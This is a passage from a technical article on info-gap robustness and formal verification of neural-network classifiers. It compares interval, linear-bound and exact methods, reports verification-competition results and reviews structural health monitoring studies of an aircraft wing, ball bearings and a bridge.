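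This is exact only as long as each ReLU unit stays on or stays off throughout the box. Above $h = 0.3$, the sum $t = x_1-x_2$ can be negative, so $b$ may be on or off, and no single linear formula describes it. *Formal Security Analysis* goes back to plain numbers for such a unit, which would stop the provable radius at 0.3. Later methods use a sloping line instead. If $t$ lies between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$, then

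$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) \le \frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l}$$

because the right side is the straight line that joins the ends of the ReLU curve. With this bound on $b$, the lowest possible score above $h=0.3$ is $1.1-3h$, and the provable radius is about 0.37.

To close the remaining gap, the program can consider two cases for the undecided unit $b$. If $b$ is on, the score is $2x_2$, which is at least zero up to $h = 0.4$. If $b$ is off, the score is $a$, which is positive. Both cases pass, so the program proves the true radius.

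| Method | Provable radius in the two-unit example |
|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.20 |
| Interval propagation with $x_1$ in three slices | 0.30 |
| Linear bounds | 0.37 |
| Linear bounds with two cases for $b$ | 0.40 |

Two entrants in the 2026 competition allow a rough comparison of splitting and linear bounds on real tasks. Agate combined plain interval bounds with splitting of the input region. SuperSimple, which its developer built as a baseline, used linear bounds without splitting. The table shows how many properties each one proved and the most that any entrant proved.

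| Networks | Inputs | Best entrant | Agate | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 139 | 85 | 54 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 418 | 162 | 161 |
| Small-image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 0 | 21 |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 121 | 0 | 120 |

Splitting did better with five inputs and linear bounds did better with hundreds or thousands, as the amount of computation each requires would suggest. But Agate is an early implementation, which may partly explain its zeros. The two also ran on different hardware.

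### Exact search

Treating every undecided unit as two cases leads to an exact answer. The usual formulation is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU unit with input $t$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $v$, a variable $\delta$ that can only be 0 or 1 records whether the unit is on:

$$v \ge 0,\quad v \ge t,\quad v \le u\,\delta,\quad v \le t - l\,(1-\delta)$$

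These constraints force $v = t$ when $\delta = 1$ and $v = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. The solver then minimizes the correct class's score minus a rival's score over the box. If the minimum is zero or more for every rival, the horizon passes. If it is negative for any rival, the solver returns an input that changes the class. A satisfiability solver uses similar constraints but determines only whether such an input exists.

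A network with $n$ undecided units can have $2^n$ combinations of on and off, or more than a quadrillion when $n = 50$. Solvers rule out most combinations without checking them, but Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, note that the underlying problems are NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Good interval or linear bounds reduce $n$ by showing that many units can't switch.

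Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal shorten the search by merging units to form a smaller network whose weights are intervals. The smaller network's outputs include every output the original could produce. In their tests on an ACAS Xu network, keeping more units took longer but gave tighter output ranges. The ranges also depended on which units they merged.

The constraints above are exact because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Worden and colleagues' damage classifier uses tanh, which has no straight pieces. Tools can still split a tanh unit's range into pieces and enclose the curve between straight lines on each one. The computed radius gets closer to the true radius as the pieces get smaller.

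### What size of network can the tools handle?

Each task in the annual competition consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property that the outputs should have and a time limit. A tool must either prove the property or produce an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track.

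| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but it had only 18 tasks, with an average time limit of 20 minutes, and some changed only a single pixel. The transformer tasks allowed every pixel to change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range and had a time limit of 100 seconds. Transformers' internal operations are also harder to bound than ReLUs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets and left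 out many easy images, so the percentages for those sets understate how well the tool would do on an ordinary test set.

One entrant, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. No one found a counterexample, but almost none of these tasks have known counterexamples, so the set is a weak test of whether a tool's proofs are correct. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other sets.

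The damage classifier that Worden and colleagues studied is tiny by comparison. It has nine inputs, four hidden units and nine outputs, with 85 weights and constants in total. Engineers who use networks of that size have little reason to rely on plain interval radii today, unless they need to compute a very large number of them.

For larger networks, computing exact answers for a whole test set still takes a long time. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make them robust and easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. It failed to resolve 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each, and those tasks alone took almost five weeks of computing time.

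The worst-case accuracy is uncertain when the verifier leaves some images undecided. α,β-CROWN proved that one of the CIFAR-10 networks classifies 66.0% of the images correctly under any errors of up to 2/255 in each pixel, and it left 6.6% undecided. The worst-case accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the same network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The narrower network has the higher proven accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust at that horizon.

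Proofs also depend on the software being correct. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN for one. Near a decision boundary, rounding can also make two programs that run the same network disagree about the class. Ladner and colleagues put a counterexample in a separate category if it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. The radius is the horizon at which the worst input is almost tied between two classes, so a search for it always ends at such a borderline case, and the last few digits of the result mean little.

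### Why random sampling gives only an upper estimate

An analyst could instead draw random inputs from the box and run each one through the network. If the network misclassifies one of them, the true radius is smaller than that input's distance from the recording. Even if it classifies them all correctly, this doesn't prove that the prediction is safe, because the network may misclassify inputs that lie between the samples.

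Random sampling can substantially overestimate the robustness radius, even for a simple classifier. Suppose the score is the sum of the features, each feature can be off by up to $h$, and $h$ is 25% larger than the true radius. With two features, about one random input in 50 changes the class. With nine features, only about one in a million does, because nearly all the errors must be large and in the same direction. An analyst who drew 10,000 samples in the nine-feature case would probably see no change of class and overestimate the radius by at least 25%.

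A directed search is better than random sampling at finding misclassified inputs. One such method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the correct class's score fastest, and returns it to the box whenever it leaves. SuperSimple starts with a directed search and tries to prove the property only if the search fails. But a directed search can also miss misclassified inputs. The 2026 competition included a set of tasks with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with this kind of search.

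SobolBox, another entrant, spreads its samples evenly and then searches around the most extreme outputs. If none of the outputs it finds violate the property, it can report the network as safe. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers penalised none of the 115 properties it declared safe on ACAS Xu, but they penalised two of its answers on a set of 21 tasks with image-generating networks.

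A search is most useful alongside a proof, because the proof gives a lower bound on the radius and the search gives an upper bound. In the two-unit example, interval propagation proves that the radius is at least 0.2. A search that finds the misclassified input $(1,\ -0.01)$ shows that the radius is below 0.41. The third network's radius of 0.3 falls inside that range, so the analyst can't rank the two networks without a tighter proven bound or a closer counterexample.

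## What did the first neural-network experiments find?

Info-gap analysis of trained neural networks began with experiments in *Evaluation of Neural Network Robust Reliability Using Information-Gap Theory* (2006), by Pierce, Ben-Haim and two other engineers. They trained multilayer perceptrons by conventional methods and then computed how uncertainty in the inputs could change the outputs. The network that did best when the inputs were nearly exact was generally not the best when they were more uncertain. Technion's list of info-gap publications includes another 2006 paper, by Pierce, Worden and Manson, about neural networks that detect damage. The idea of a classifier's info-gap robustness also draws on Ben-Haim's general definition, which comes from his 2006 book.

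Worden and colleagues presented slides at the University of Bristol on 20 April 2006 with detailed figures for one experiment, on an aircraft wing. All the wing figures below come from those slides or from calculations based on them, so they rest on a single study.

### Nine missing panels

The wing belonged to a Gnat, a small British military jet. Manson, Worden and Allman (2003) could not damage the aircraft, so in *Experimental Validation of a Structural Health Monitoring Methodology* they removed inspection panels and tried to work out from the vibration which panel was missing. Engineers can put a panel back and repeat the measurement, which they can't do with a crack. But a network's accuracy at finding a missing panel is weak evidence of how well it would find a crack. Bull, Worden and Manson (2018) later used the same data to build a damage locator in *Active learning for semi-supervised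 structural health monitoring*.

Twelve accelerometers measured the wing's response to forced vibration. The engineers compared the vibration at pairs of sensors by calculating a quantity called transmissibility at 1,024 frequencies between 1,024 and 2,048 Hz. They then picked out nine features by hand, choosing the parts of these spectra that responded best to the removal of a particular panel. They turned each feature into a novelty value, which measures how far a recording lies from recordings of the wing in its normal condition. For each feature they had 700 normal recordings and 1,800 others, which they divided into training, validation and test sets. The test set had 594 recordings, 66 for each missing panel.

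Each of the networks' nine outputs represented one missing panel, and none represented an intact wing. The networks could therefore locate damage only after another method had detected it, and the robustness figures don't cover false alarms.

The engineers trained 100 networks for each hidden-layer size from 1 to 15 units, 1,500 in total. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also tends to limit how far an input error can move the output. The highest validation accuracy, 97.3%, came from network 85 of the 100 with four hidden units. This network correctly classified 552 of the 594 test recordings (92.9%). It recognised the seventh panel every time and the third panel 58 times out of 66.

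Most of the drop from 97.3% to 92.9% probably happened because the test recordings were harder, rather than because a lucky network was picked. The accuracies of all 100 four-unit networks ranged from 90.7% to 97.3% on the validation set and from 87.7% to 93.6% on the test set, so both ends of the range fell by three to four points.

### Counting the possible classes

Worden and colleagues let every feature of a test recording be off by up to $h$, passed the resulting intervals through the network, and listed every class consistent with the output intervals. At $h=0$, each list has one class. In the example on the slides, the true class of the recording is 1, and its list has three classes at $h=0.06$.

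A recording is a "hit" if its list includes the correct class. Worden and colleagues use hits to define three measures:

- The best case is the percentage of recordings that are hits.
- The worst case is that percentage minus the percentage of recordings that are hits with more than one possible class.
- The opportunity is the best case minus the network's "crisp" accuracy, meaning its accuracy at $h=0$.

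The subtraction leaves only the recordings whose sole possible class is the correct one, so the worst case is the worst-case accuracy defined earlier.

Suppose a network classifies eight out of ten recordings correctly at $h=0$. At some larger horizon, five recordings have only the correct class on their lists, four have the correct class and at least one other, and one has only a wrong class. The best-case accuracy is 90%, the worst-case accuracy is 50%, and the opportunity is 10 percentage points.

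A recording with two possible classes counts the same as one with all nine. Worden and colleagues mention that the count could reflect the number of possible classes, but theirs doesn't. A mechanic might care about the difference, because checking two panels is much less work than checking nine.

The best case rises with $h$ for any network, because a larger box can add classes to a list but can't remove any. Once every list contains all nine classes, the best case is 100%, the worst case is zero, and the engineers have learned nothing about which panel is missing. They can't turn a high best case into correct answers, because they don't know which class on each list is right.

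The opportunity measure also rates inaccurate networks higher at large horizons. Network 85 misclassifies 42 recordings, so its opportunity can't exceed 7.1 percentage points. The opportunity of the network with the lowest test accuracy, 87.7%, could reach 12.3 points. Ben-Haim's opportuneness function doesn't have quite the same problem, because it fixes the better outcome in advance and finds the smallest horizon at which that outcome becomes possible.

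Interval propagation also works less well for the best case than for the worst. If the intervals are too wide, the computed worst-case accuracy is too low, which is a safe mistake. But the computed best-case accuracy is too high, because a class can be listed as possible even though no input in the box produces it. To prove that a better outcome is possible, the analyst must find actual inputs that produce it.

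### Worst-case accuracy across 100 networks

Worden and colleagues computed the worst-case accuracy of all 100 four-unit networks at 22 horizons. The table gives the highest and lowest values at six of these horizons, with the network's number in brackets.

| Horizon $h$ | Highest worst-case accuracy | Lowest worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.60% (71) | 87.71% (48) |
| 0.002 | 92.26% (10) | 82.49% (48) |
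| 0.01 | 84.85% (74) | 67.68% (46) |
| 0.02 | 74.58% (74) | 38.72% (46) |
| 0.05 | 40.07% (93) | 3.54% (26) |
| 0.1 | 9.76% (21) | 0.00% (66) |

The best and worst networks are 6 percentage points apart without input error and 36 points apart at $h=0.02$. An engineer who looked only at test accuracy would therefore see little sign of how much the networks differ in their computed tolerance.

The table also shows preference reversal, with seven different networks ranking first across the 22 horizons. Network 71 has the highest test accuracy but ranks first only at $h=0$. At the smallest non-zero horizon, 0.002, its worst-case accuracy is at most network 10's 92.26%, so in the worst case it classifies at least 8 fewer recordings correctly than the 556 it gets right at $h=0$.

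Some of these changes hardly matter, such as the several swaps among networks 57, 74 and 93 between 0.008 and 0.03. Worst-case accuracy can't rise as $h$ increases, so a network's value at one horizon is a minimum for its value at every smaller one. At 0.018, for instance, network 93 leads with 76.77%, but network 74 must have at least 74.58%, its value at 0.02. The same reasoning at the other horizons puts network 74 within 2.2 points of the leader from 0.008 to 0.03. An engineer who expected errors in that range could pick network 74 and ignore the swaps.

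At the horizon $h=0.1$, none of the 100 networks can guarantee an accuracy of 11.1%. A classifier that ignores its inputs and always names the same panel achieves that accuracy however large the errors are, because it is right for 66 of the 594 recordings.

### From worst-case accuracy to robustness

The slides compare networks at a chosen horizon. An info-gap analysis normally starts from a requirement and finds the largest horizon at which the requirement is still met. Readers can also do this with the full table of 22 horizons, but they can only narrow each robustness to a range between two neighbouring horizons.

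| Required accuracy | Robustness of the least robust network | Robustness of the most robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.002 to 0.004 |
| 80% | 0.002 to 0.004 | 0.014 to 0.016 |
| 60% | 0.012 to 0.014 | 0.030 to 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.016 to 0.018 | 0.040 to 0.045 |

If the operator needs 80% accuracy, the most robust network tolerates at least 3.5 times as much error as the least robust one. If the operator needs 90%, even the most robust network tolerates an error of less than 0.004. Lowering the requirement from 90% to 80% makes the largest error that any of the networks can tolerate at least 3.5 times as large.

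These values are in the units of the novelty features, and the slides don't give the features' typical size. A reader can compare the networks with each other, but can't tell whether a cold day would change the features by 0.001 or by 0.1.

Engineers who choose a network at a fixed horizon need to know which horizon to use. Sbarufatti, Manson and Worden (2014) faced this problem in *A numerically-enhanced machine learning approach to damage diagnosis*. They cut a slot of increasing length in an aluminium plate and trained networks on simulated ultrasonic waves to estimate its position and length. They then used interval propagation to see how input errors would affect the estimates. They let each input vary by 6% of its value, because their simulations differed from measurements on the real plate by 6% on average. They acknowledge that engineers usually don't have such a figure in real applications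 and have to guess it from the literature or their own modelling experience. The 6% also left out the effects of temperature, humidity and load, which would require a wider interval.

An engineer who starts from a requirement of 80% can choose the most robust network without guessing how large the errors will be. But deciding whether that network's robustness of 0.014 is enough to put it into service still requires some idea of the size of the errors.

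### Did the analysis produce better networks?

Worden and colleagues conclude that their technique gives a "significant improvement over crisp network training". They support this with a graph of worst-case accuracy against $h$ for four networks. Network 71 has the highest accuracy at $h=0$, and network 74 has the highest worst-case accuracy at $h=0.01$. The other two each rank lowest on one of these measures.

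According to the abstract by Pierce and colleagues, conventional optimization produced the networks and the info-gap analysis came afterwards. The phrase "network training" is therefore misleading, although Harvey and colleagues, who include Worden, also later described the 2006 work as applying info-gap theory to training. Any improvement comes from choosing a different network, which can be no better than the best of the 100 that ordinary training produced.

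The comparison is also circular at $h=0.01$. Worden and colleagues picked network 74 because it had the highest worst-case accuracy there, so network 71 could at best have tied with it. This would be true even if the 100 networks differed only by chance.

The slides appear to use the same recordings to choose the networks and to compare them, whereas a fair test would use separate sets. At $h=0$, the lowest and highest values in the interval table are 87.71% for network 48 and 93.60% for network 71. These match the lowest and highest test accuracies in the slides' summary of ordinary training, so the interval analysis seems to have used the test set. Network 71 therefore does not represent ordinary practice well, because an engineer following the usual procedure would have chosen network 85 on the validation data. A better experiment would choose one network by validation accuracy and another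 by worst-case accuracy on the validation set, then compute both networks' curves on the test set.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the large differences between networks. If the 594 recordings are independent, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about one percentage point at 93% and two points at 60%. Repeated recordings of one wing may not be independent, so the real uncertainty could be larger, but the 36-point gap at $h=0.02$ is many times the standard error. An engineer who used worst-case accuracy to avoid networks like 46 would probably avoid them on new recordings too. The evidence for preferring network 74 to network 57 or 93 is much weaker, particularly because the engineer is choosing the best of 100.

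Part of the gap may also come from the calculation, because interval bounds can be looser for one network than for another. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves limits on what interval arithmetic can establish even for networks with a single hidden layer, though its results are for ReLU units rather than tanh. The wing networks are small enough that tighter methods could determine how much of the 36-point gap is real.

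Even exact worst-case accuracies wouldn't show that network 74 works better on a real wing. In the worst case, each of the nine features errs in whichever direction does the most harm, separately for every recording. A change in temperature might instead shift the features together, in a direction that harms network 74 more than network 71. Worden and colleagues motivate their method with the concern that noise in service may be very different from noise in the training data, but the slides don't include a test on recordings made under different conditions, which would be the most direct evidence for their claim.

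### The Gaussian and breast-cancer examples

Pierce and colleagues also applied the same procedure to a two-input network that classified points from a known Gaussian distribution and to a network that sorted cases from a breast-cancer database into two classes. The paper's abstract doesn't give accuracies or robustness values for either network, so its general statement about changing rankings doesn't include how often the rankings changed or by how much.

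Because the distribution in the Gaussian problem is known, an engineer can calculate the probability that each network misclassifies a new point, both with exact inputs and with any chosen kind of random error. The engineer can then check whether the network with the larger info-gap robustness also makes fewer mistakes. Real recordings from a wing don't allow this check, because nobody knows the distribution of the errors. The abstract doesn't report a comparison between robustness and the probability of misclassification.

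In a two-class problem like the breast-cancer one, a case with both classes on its list could belong to either. The worst-case count gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight, so the analyst would need a separate requirement for each, as with the bridge alarms.

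## What changes when the uncertainty lies in raw signals, weights or training data?

The wing analysis let each of the nine features be off by the same amount. But a loose cable changes the vibration signal, which may cause a tiny error in one computed feature and a large error in another. An analyst can instead place the uncertainty in the signal, the network's weights or the training data. The definition of robustness stays the same, but the uncertainty sets and the calculations change.

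### Raw signals

Harvey and colleagues treated the signal as uncertain when they compared classifiers of a ball bearing's condition. They tested a healthy bearing, one with a damaged ball and one with a fault in its outer ring, on a rig that turned a shaft at a steady 1,000 revolutions per minute. An accelerometer on the bearing housing made 5,120 recordings for each condition. Each recording contained 540 readings and lasted about a fifth of a second. The team took the rig apart and rebuilt it eight times per bearing to reduce the effect of any one assembly.

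A program called Autofead designed the classifiers. It starts with random sequences of simple operations on the signal, keeps those that separate the classes best, and recombines or alters them. Each candidate reduced a recording to at most two features and passed them to a simple standard classifier, so none was a neural network. Autofead produced 9.5 million candidates using a tenth of the recordings. Harvey and colleagues then took the 100 candidates with the best training scores and compared them on the other 13,824 recordings.

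Harvey and colleagues' info-gap model lets every reading be off by up to $h$ standard deviations of the test signals. They used INTLAB to pass the resulting intervals through each candidate's formulas, turning each recording into a box in feature space. Of the 100 candidates, A had both the best training score and the highest test accuracy. At $h=0.014$, which they describe as very small, its worst-case accuracy was 0%. Candidate B's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 85.5%.

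The ranking also depended on the required accuracy. Candidate C was the most robust at 50%, B from 60% to 89%, and D at 90%. B's accuracy is only 91.8% without any error, which leaves little margin above 90%. A was not among the ten most robust candidates at any of the five requirements that Harvey and colleagues list.

They computed robustness for only 100 of the 9.5 million candidates, and Autofead had selected candidates for their training scores. One of the candidates they left out may have been more robust.

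### Why the most accurate candidate failed

Both of A's features end with a sum over the whole signal. B's features end by sorting the values and picking one by rank, such as the 86th percentile. Harvey and colleagues attribute B's robustness mainly to this difference, because a sum accumulates the errors of all its terms. If each of 540 readings can be off by up to $r$, their sum can be off by up to $540r$, but a reading picked by rank can be off by only up to $r$.

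This explanation is incomplete, because the classifier's robustness depends on how far a feature can move compared with the distance between the classes. Dividing the sum by 540 gives the average, which can be off by at most $r$, but the classifier gives the same answers as before if the engineer also divides the thresholds by 540.

For example, suppose every reading from a healthy bearing is 0, and a fault raises 5 of the 540 readings to 1. The sum is then 0 for a healthy bearing and 5 for a faulty one, so a classifier that compares the sum with a threshold of 2.5 tolerates an error of $2.5/540$, or about 0.005, in each reading. A classifier that compares the largest reading with a threshold of 0.5 tolerates an error of 0.5. If the fault instead raised all 540 readings to 1, and the sum's threshold moved to 270, both classifiers would tolerate 0.5. A sum is therefore a fragile feature when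 a fault changes only a few readings but errors can affect all of them.

Some of A's 0% may also come from the interval arithmetic. One of A's features takes the difference between neighbouring values three times, and each step doubles the possible error, from $r$ to $2r$, $4r$ and $8r$. The $8r$ bound is exact for any single value, because the third difference of four readings is $x_4 - 3x_3 + 3x_2 - x_1$, which moves by $8r$ if every reading errs by $r$ in the most harmful direction. One of B's features takes differences four times, so its values can move by $16r$.

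The bounds can become loose when the formula adds the differences, because neighbouring differences share readings. For the readings 0, 1, 2, 3, the absolute differences add up to 3. As long as the readings keep rising, this sum equals the last reading minus the first, so it can change by at most $2r$. Interval arithmetic allows $2r$ for each of the three differences, or $6r$ in total. For the readings 0, 1, 0, 1, the sum is also 3, but the errors can increase all three differences at once, so $6r$ is exact. With 540 readings, the bound may be exact for a zigzag signal and 539 times as wide as necessary for a steadily rising one.

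A vibration signal lies between these extremes, so the calculation probably overstates A's sensitivity, but the published results don't show by how much. The boxes add to the overestimate because they treat the two features as independent, although both come from the same signal. B's bounds are also loose, since its differences can't all rise together either. A directed search could have settled the matter by finding actual error signals that change A's answers, but Harvey and colleagues don't report such a search.

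They also didn't test the ranking on field data. They conclude that robustness "should provide an improved evaluation criterion" for real systems, but all the recordings came from one rig at one speed.

Their set of errors also leaves out some ordinary changes. If the signal were a pure tone at 100 Hz, a delay of one reading would change some values by about 0.35 standard deviations, 25 times the horizon at which A failed. A slightly different shaft speed shifts the signal in this way, and the shift grows over the recording. The set at $h=0.014$ therefore excludes a small change of speed but includes errors that alternate in sign from one reading to the next, which a change of temperature is unlikely to cause. Recordings at 1,100 revolutions per minute would have been a simple first test of whether B works better than A outside the original conditions.

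### Weights

Engineers can usually read a trained network's weights exactly. The weights become uncertain if a device stores them with fewer digits or a memory fault alters them. An analyst may also treat them as estimates that more training data would have changed.

Interval propagation needs one new step for uncertain weights. If a weight lies between $\underline w$ and $\overline w$ and its input between $\underline x$ and $\overline x$, the product lies between the smallest and the largest of

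$$\underline w\,\underline x,\quad \underline w\,\overline x,\quad \overline w\,\underline x,\quad \overline w\,\overline x$$

For example, a weight in $[-1,2]$ and an input in $[1,3]$ give products from $-3$ to 6. The unit adds these intervals and an interval for its constant, then applies the activation function as before. Sultana, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification* that the calculation is simpler when a layer's inputs can't be negative, as after a ReLU.

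It is harder to decide when errors in two different weights count as equally large. For example, suppose a network computes $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ and must output at least 0.5 when $x=1$. The weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1,\ 1)$ and $(4,\ 0.25)$ both give an output of 1. They also give matching outputs for every other input, because multiplying $w_1$ by a positive number and dividing $w_2$ by the same number doesn't change the output.

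If each weight can be off by up to $h$, the robustness of the first network is the solution of $(1-h)^2 = 0.5$, which is 0.293. For the second network, the equation is

$$(4-h)(0.25-h) = 0.5$$

and the solution is 0.121. With the weights $(100,\ 0.01)$ the robustness falls to about 0.005. An analyst who compared these networks by absolute weight error would rank one far above another although they compute the same function.

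Measuring the error as a fraction of each weight removes this discrepancy. The lowest output is then $(1-h)^2$ for all three networks, and the robustness is 0.293. If the input can also be off by the same fraction, the lowest output is $(1-h)^3$ and the robustness drops to 0.206.

Even networks that compute the same function can tolerate different amounts of relative error. Suppose two hidden units both compute $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the output is $101a - 100a$, which is again 1 at $x=1$. If only the output weights are uncertain, the lowest output is $1 - 201h$, so the network tolerates an error of about 0.25%, compared with 50% for a network that outputs $1\cdot a$.

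The right measure depends on where the errors come from. A chip that stores all weights in steps of the same size makes absolute errors, so the weights $(4,\ 0.25)$ are more fragile on such a chip. Floating-point storage makes errors roughly in proportion to the weight. In both cases the analysis applies to the network as a device stores it. The result is hard to interpret as a guide to how far to trust the function the network has learned, because it depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights training produced.

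### Networks with interval weights

Betancourt, Freitag and Muhanna (2021), in *Damage Detection for Structural Health Monitoring Under Uncertainty*, trained networks with interval inputs and interval weights to detect damage on the Z24, a concrete bridge in Switzerland. Engineers had monitored the bridge for almost a year and deliberately damaged it in the last month before its demolition. Betancourt and colleagues used 21 accelerometer channels and a network with two hidden layers of 500 units, and kept 30% of the data for testing.

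They gave one sensor an uncertainty of 10% and tried two levels for all the others. They also compared stochastic gradient descent, using a learning rate that falls and periodically restarts, with their own interval version of Adam, a common training algorithm that adapts the learning rate.

| Uncertainty of the other sensors | Accuracy with gradient descent | Accuracy with interval Adam |
|---|---|---|
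| 1% | 95.8% | 85.3% |
| 5% | 90.6% | 72.2% |

The network gives an interval for each class, and Betancourt and colleagues pick the class whose interval has the highest midpoint. A prediction can therefore count as correct even when the intervals overlap and another class is possible, so these accuracies are not worst-case.

The class intervals aren't guaranteed bounds either. Betancourt and colleagues use a softmax formula with an interval in the numerator but only the midpoints of the scores in the denominator. If one class scores between 1.9 and 2.1 and the other between $-1$ and 3, the formula gives a range of 0.66 to 0.81 for the first class's value, but the actual range is 0.25 to 0.96.

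Accuracy fell when the network was trained on wider intervals. Betancourt and colleagues give no results for an ordinary network trained on the same data, so their results don't show that interval training makes a network more tolerant of sensor errors.

In *The use of a non-probabilistic artificial neural network to consider uncertainties* (2017), Padil, Bakhary and Hao use intervals to estimate how much stiffness a structure has lost. The network's inputs are natural frequencies and mode shapes, which describe how the structure vibrates, and its output is the stiffness of each part. Bounds on the measured inputs give lower and upper bounds on the stiffness. Padil and colleagues then compare the undamaged and damaged states using a measure called the "possibility of damage existence". If the network is accurate and the two stiffness intervals don't overlap, error within the assumed bounds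 can't explain the difference.

They tested the method on a numerical model and on a steel portal frame in a laboratory. The abstract reports better accuracy under uncertainty but gives no figures for the improvement.

Sultana and colleagues train a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution for each weight, and convert the distributions into interval weights. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 91.0% on handwritten digits and from 58.9% to 82.5% on small pictures of clothing. The Bayesian network's accuracy was low for such simple images, so the gains may be poor evidence of how the method would compare with a good classifier. These are also ordinary test accuracies, which don't guarantee any level of accuracy for the worst weights in the intervals.

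All three are interval methods rather than full info-gap analyses. Betancourt and colleagues, for instance, fix the interval width in advance instead of finding the largest width at which the network still meets a requirement.

### Training data: the case of linear regression

Errors in the training data affect a prediction by changing the model itself. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Estimation and Forecasting*, works this out for a straight line fitted to pairs of measurements. The least-squares slope is

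$$\tilde s = \frac{\tilde\gamma}{\tilde\sigma^2}$$

where $\tilde\gamma$ is the covariance of the two variables in the data and $\tilde\sigma^2$ is the variance of the variable on the horizontal axis. The info-gap model lets each of these be off by up to a fraction $h$ of its value. The slope errs most when the covariance is too small in size and the variance is too large. The true slope is then $(1+h)/(1-h)$ times the estimate, and the error is

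$$\frac{2h}{1-h}\,|\tilde s|$$

If the user accepts a slope error of up to a fraction $\rho$ of the estimate, the robustness is

$$\hat h = \frac{\rho}{2+\rho}$$

An accepted error of 20% gives a robustness of 0.09, and an accepted error of 60% gives 0.23.

One of Ben-Haim's examples is the S–N curve, which relates the stress on a part to the number of load cycles it survives. Suppose engineers test a material at high stress and fit a line with a slope of $-5$ on logarithmic scales. Halving the stress then multiplies the predicted life by $2^5 = 32$. If the true slope is $-4$, halving the stress multiplies the life by only 16, so the predicted life is twice the true life even if the fit is right at the tested stress. To keep the slope within 20% of the estimate in either direction, the errors in the covariance and variance must stay within 9%. If only overestimates of the life matter, the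 limit is 11%.

A neural network that predicts fatigue life has no classes, so its requirement would also be a limit on its prediction error. For uncertain inputs, interval propagation works as it does in a classifier. Uncertain training data are harder to handle, because a network has no simple formula like the one for the slope.

Ben-Haim also asks whether least squares gives the most robust slope. A slope 15% steeper than the least-squares estimate is less robust when the user accepts only small errors, but more robust when $\rho$ exceeds about 0.47. At $\rho = 0.6$ its robustness is 0.27, compared with 0.23 for least squares. A slope 15% shallower is always less robust. The steeper slope can be more robust because the possible slopes extend further above the estimate than below it. At $h=0.2$ they range from 0.67 to 1.5 times the estimate, so a slightly steeper line is closer to the middle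 of the range. This advantage depends on the info-gap model. If the analyst placed a symmetric interval directly on the slope, least squares would be the most robust choice at every $\rho$.

Economic data show how large such errors can be. *Linear Regression and Forecasting with Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2023) gives the slope of US inflation against unemployment as $-0.87$ for 1961–1967 and $-3.34$ for 1980–1983. The info-gap model of the earlier data includes the later slope only if $h$ is at least 0.59. Someone in 1967 who could accept a slope error of 60% would have computed a robustness of 0.23, and the calculation would not have revealed that the slope was about to change by much more.

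Rybnikova, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2024), in *Info-gap robustness analysis of linear regression*, apply the approach to an epidemiological example. They are concerned that data may differ in important ways between places, and between the periods before and after the Covid-19 pandemic began, and that these differences have no reliable probabilities. According to the abstract, they find that predictions have no robustness if they must be as accurate as estimated, that the preferred regression can change with the accuracy required, and that leaving out some variables can be useful. A likely reason for the last finding is that each variable adds another uncertain coefficient, whose possible error may outweigh the improvement in fit. The abstract gives no robustness values, so the size of these effects is unclear.

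### What a neural-network version would require

Let $D$ be a training set, $A(D)$ the network that training produces from it, and $R$ the accuracy of that network on a fixed test set. The robustness to errors in the recorded training set $\tilde D$ is

$$\hat h(A,r_c) = \max\Big\{h : \min_{D\in U(h,\tilde D)} R(A(D)) \ge r_c\Big\}$$

The analyst first has to decide how a training set can be wrong. In structural monitoring, some labels may be wrong, a sensor may have drifted, or a whole type of damage may be missing. The analyst must also hold constant the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights, because otherwise the network would vary between training runs even with the same data.

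Finding the minimum is the main obstacle, because every possible training set produces a different network. Suppose the only uncertainty is that exactly five labels are wrong in a training set the size of Autofead's, which had 1,536 recordings in three classes. There are more than two quadrillion ways to choose and change five labels, and each would require training a new network.

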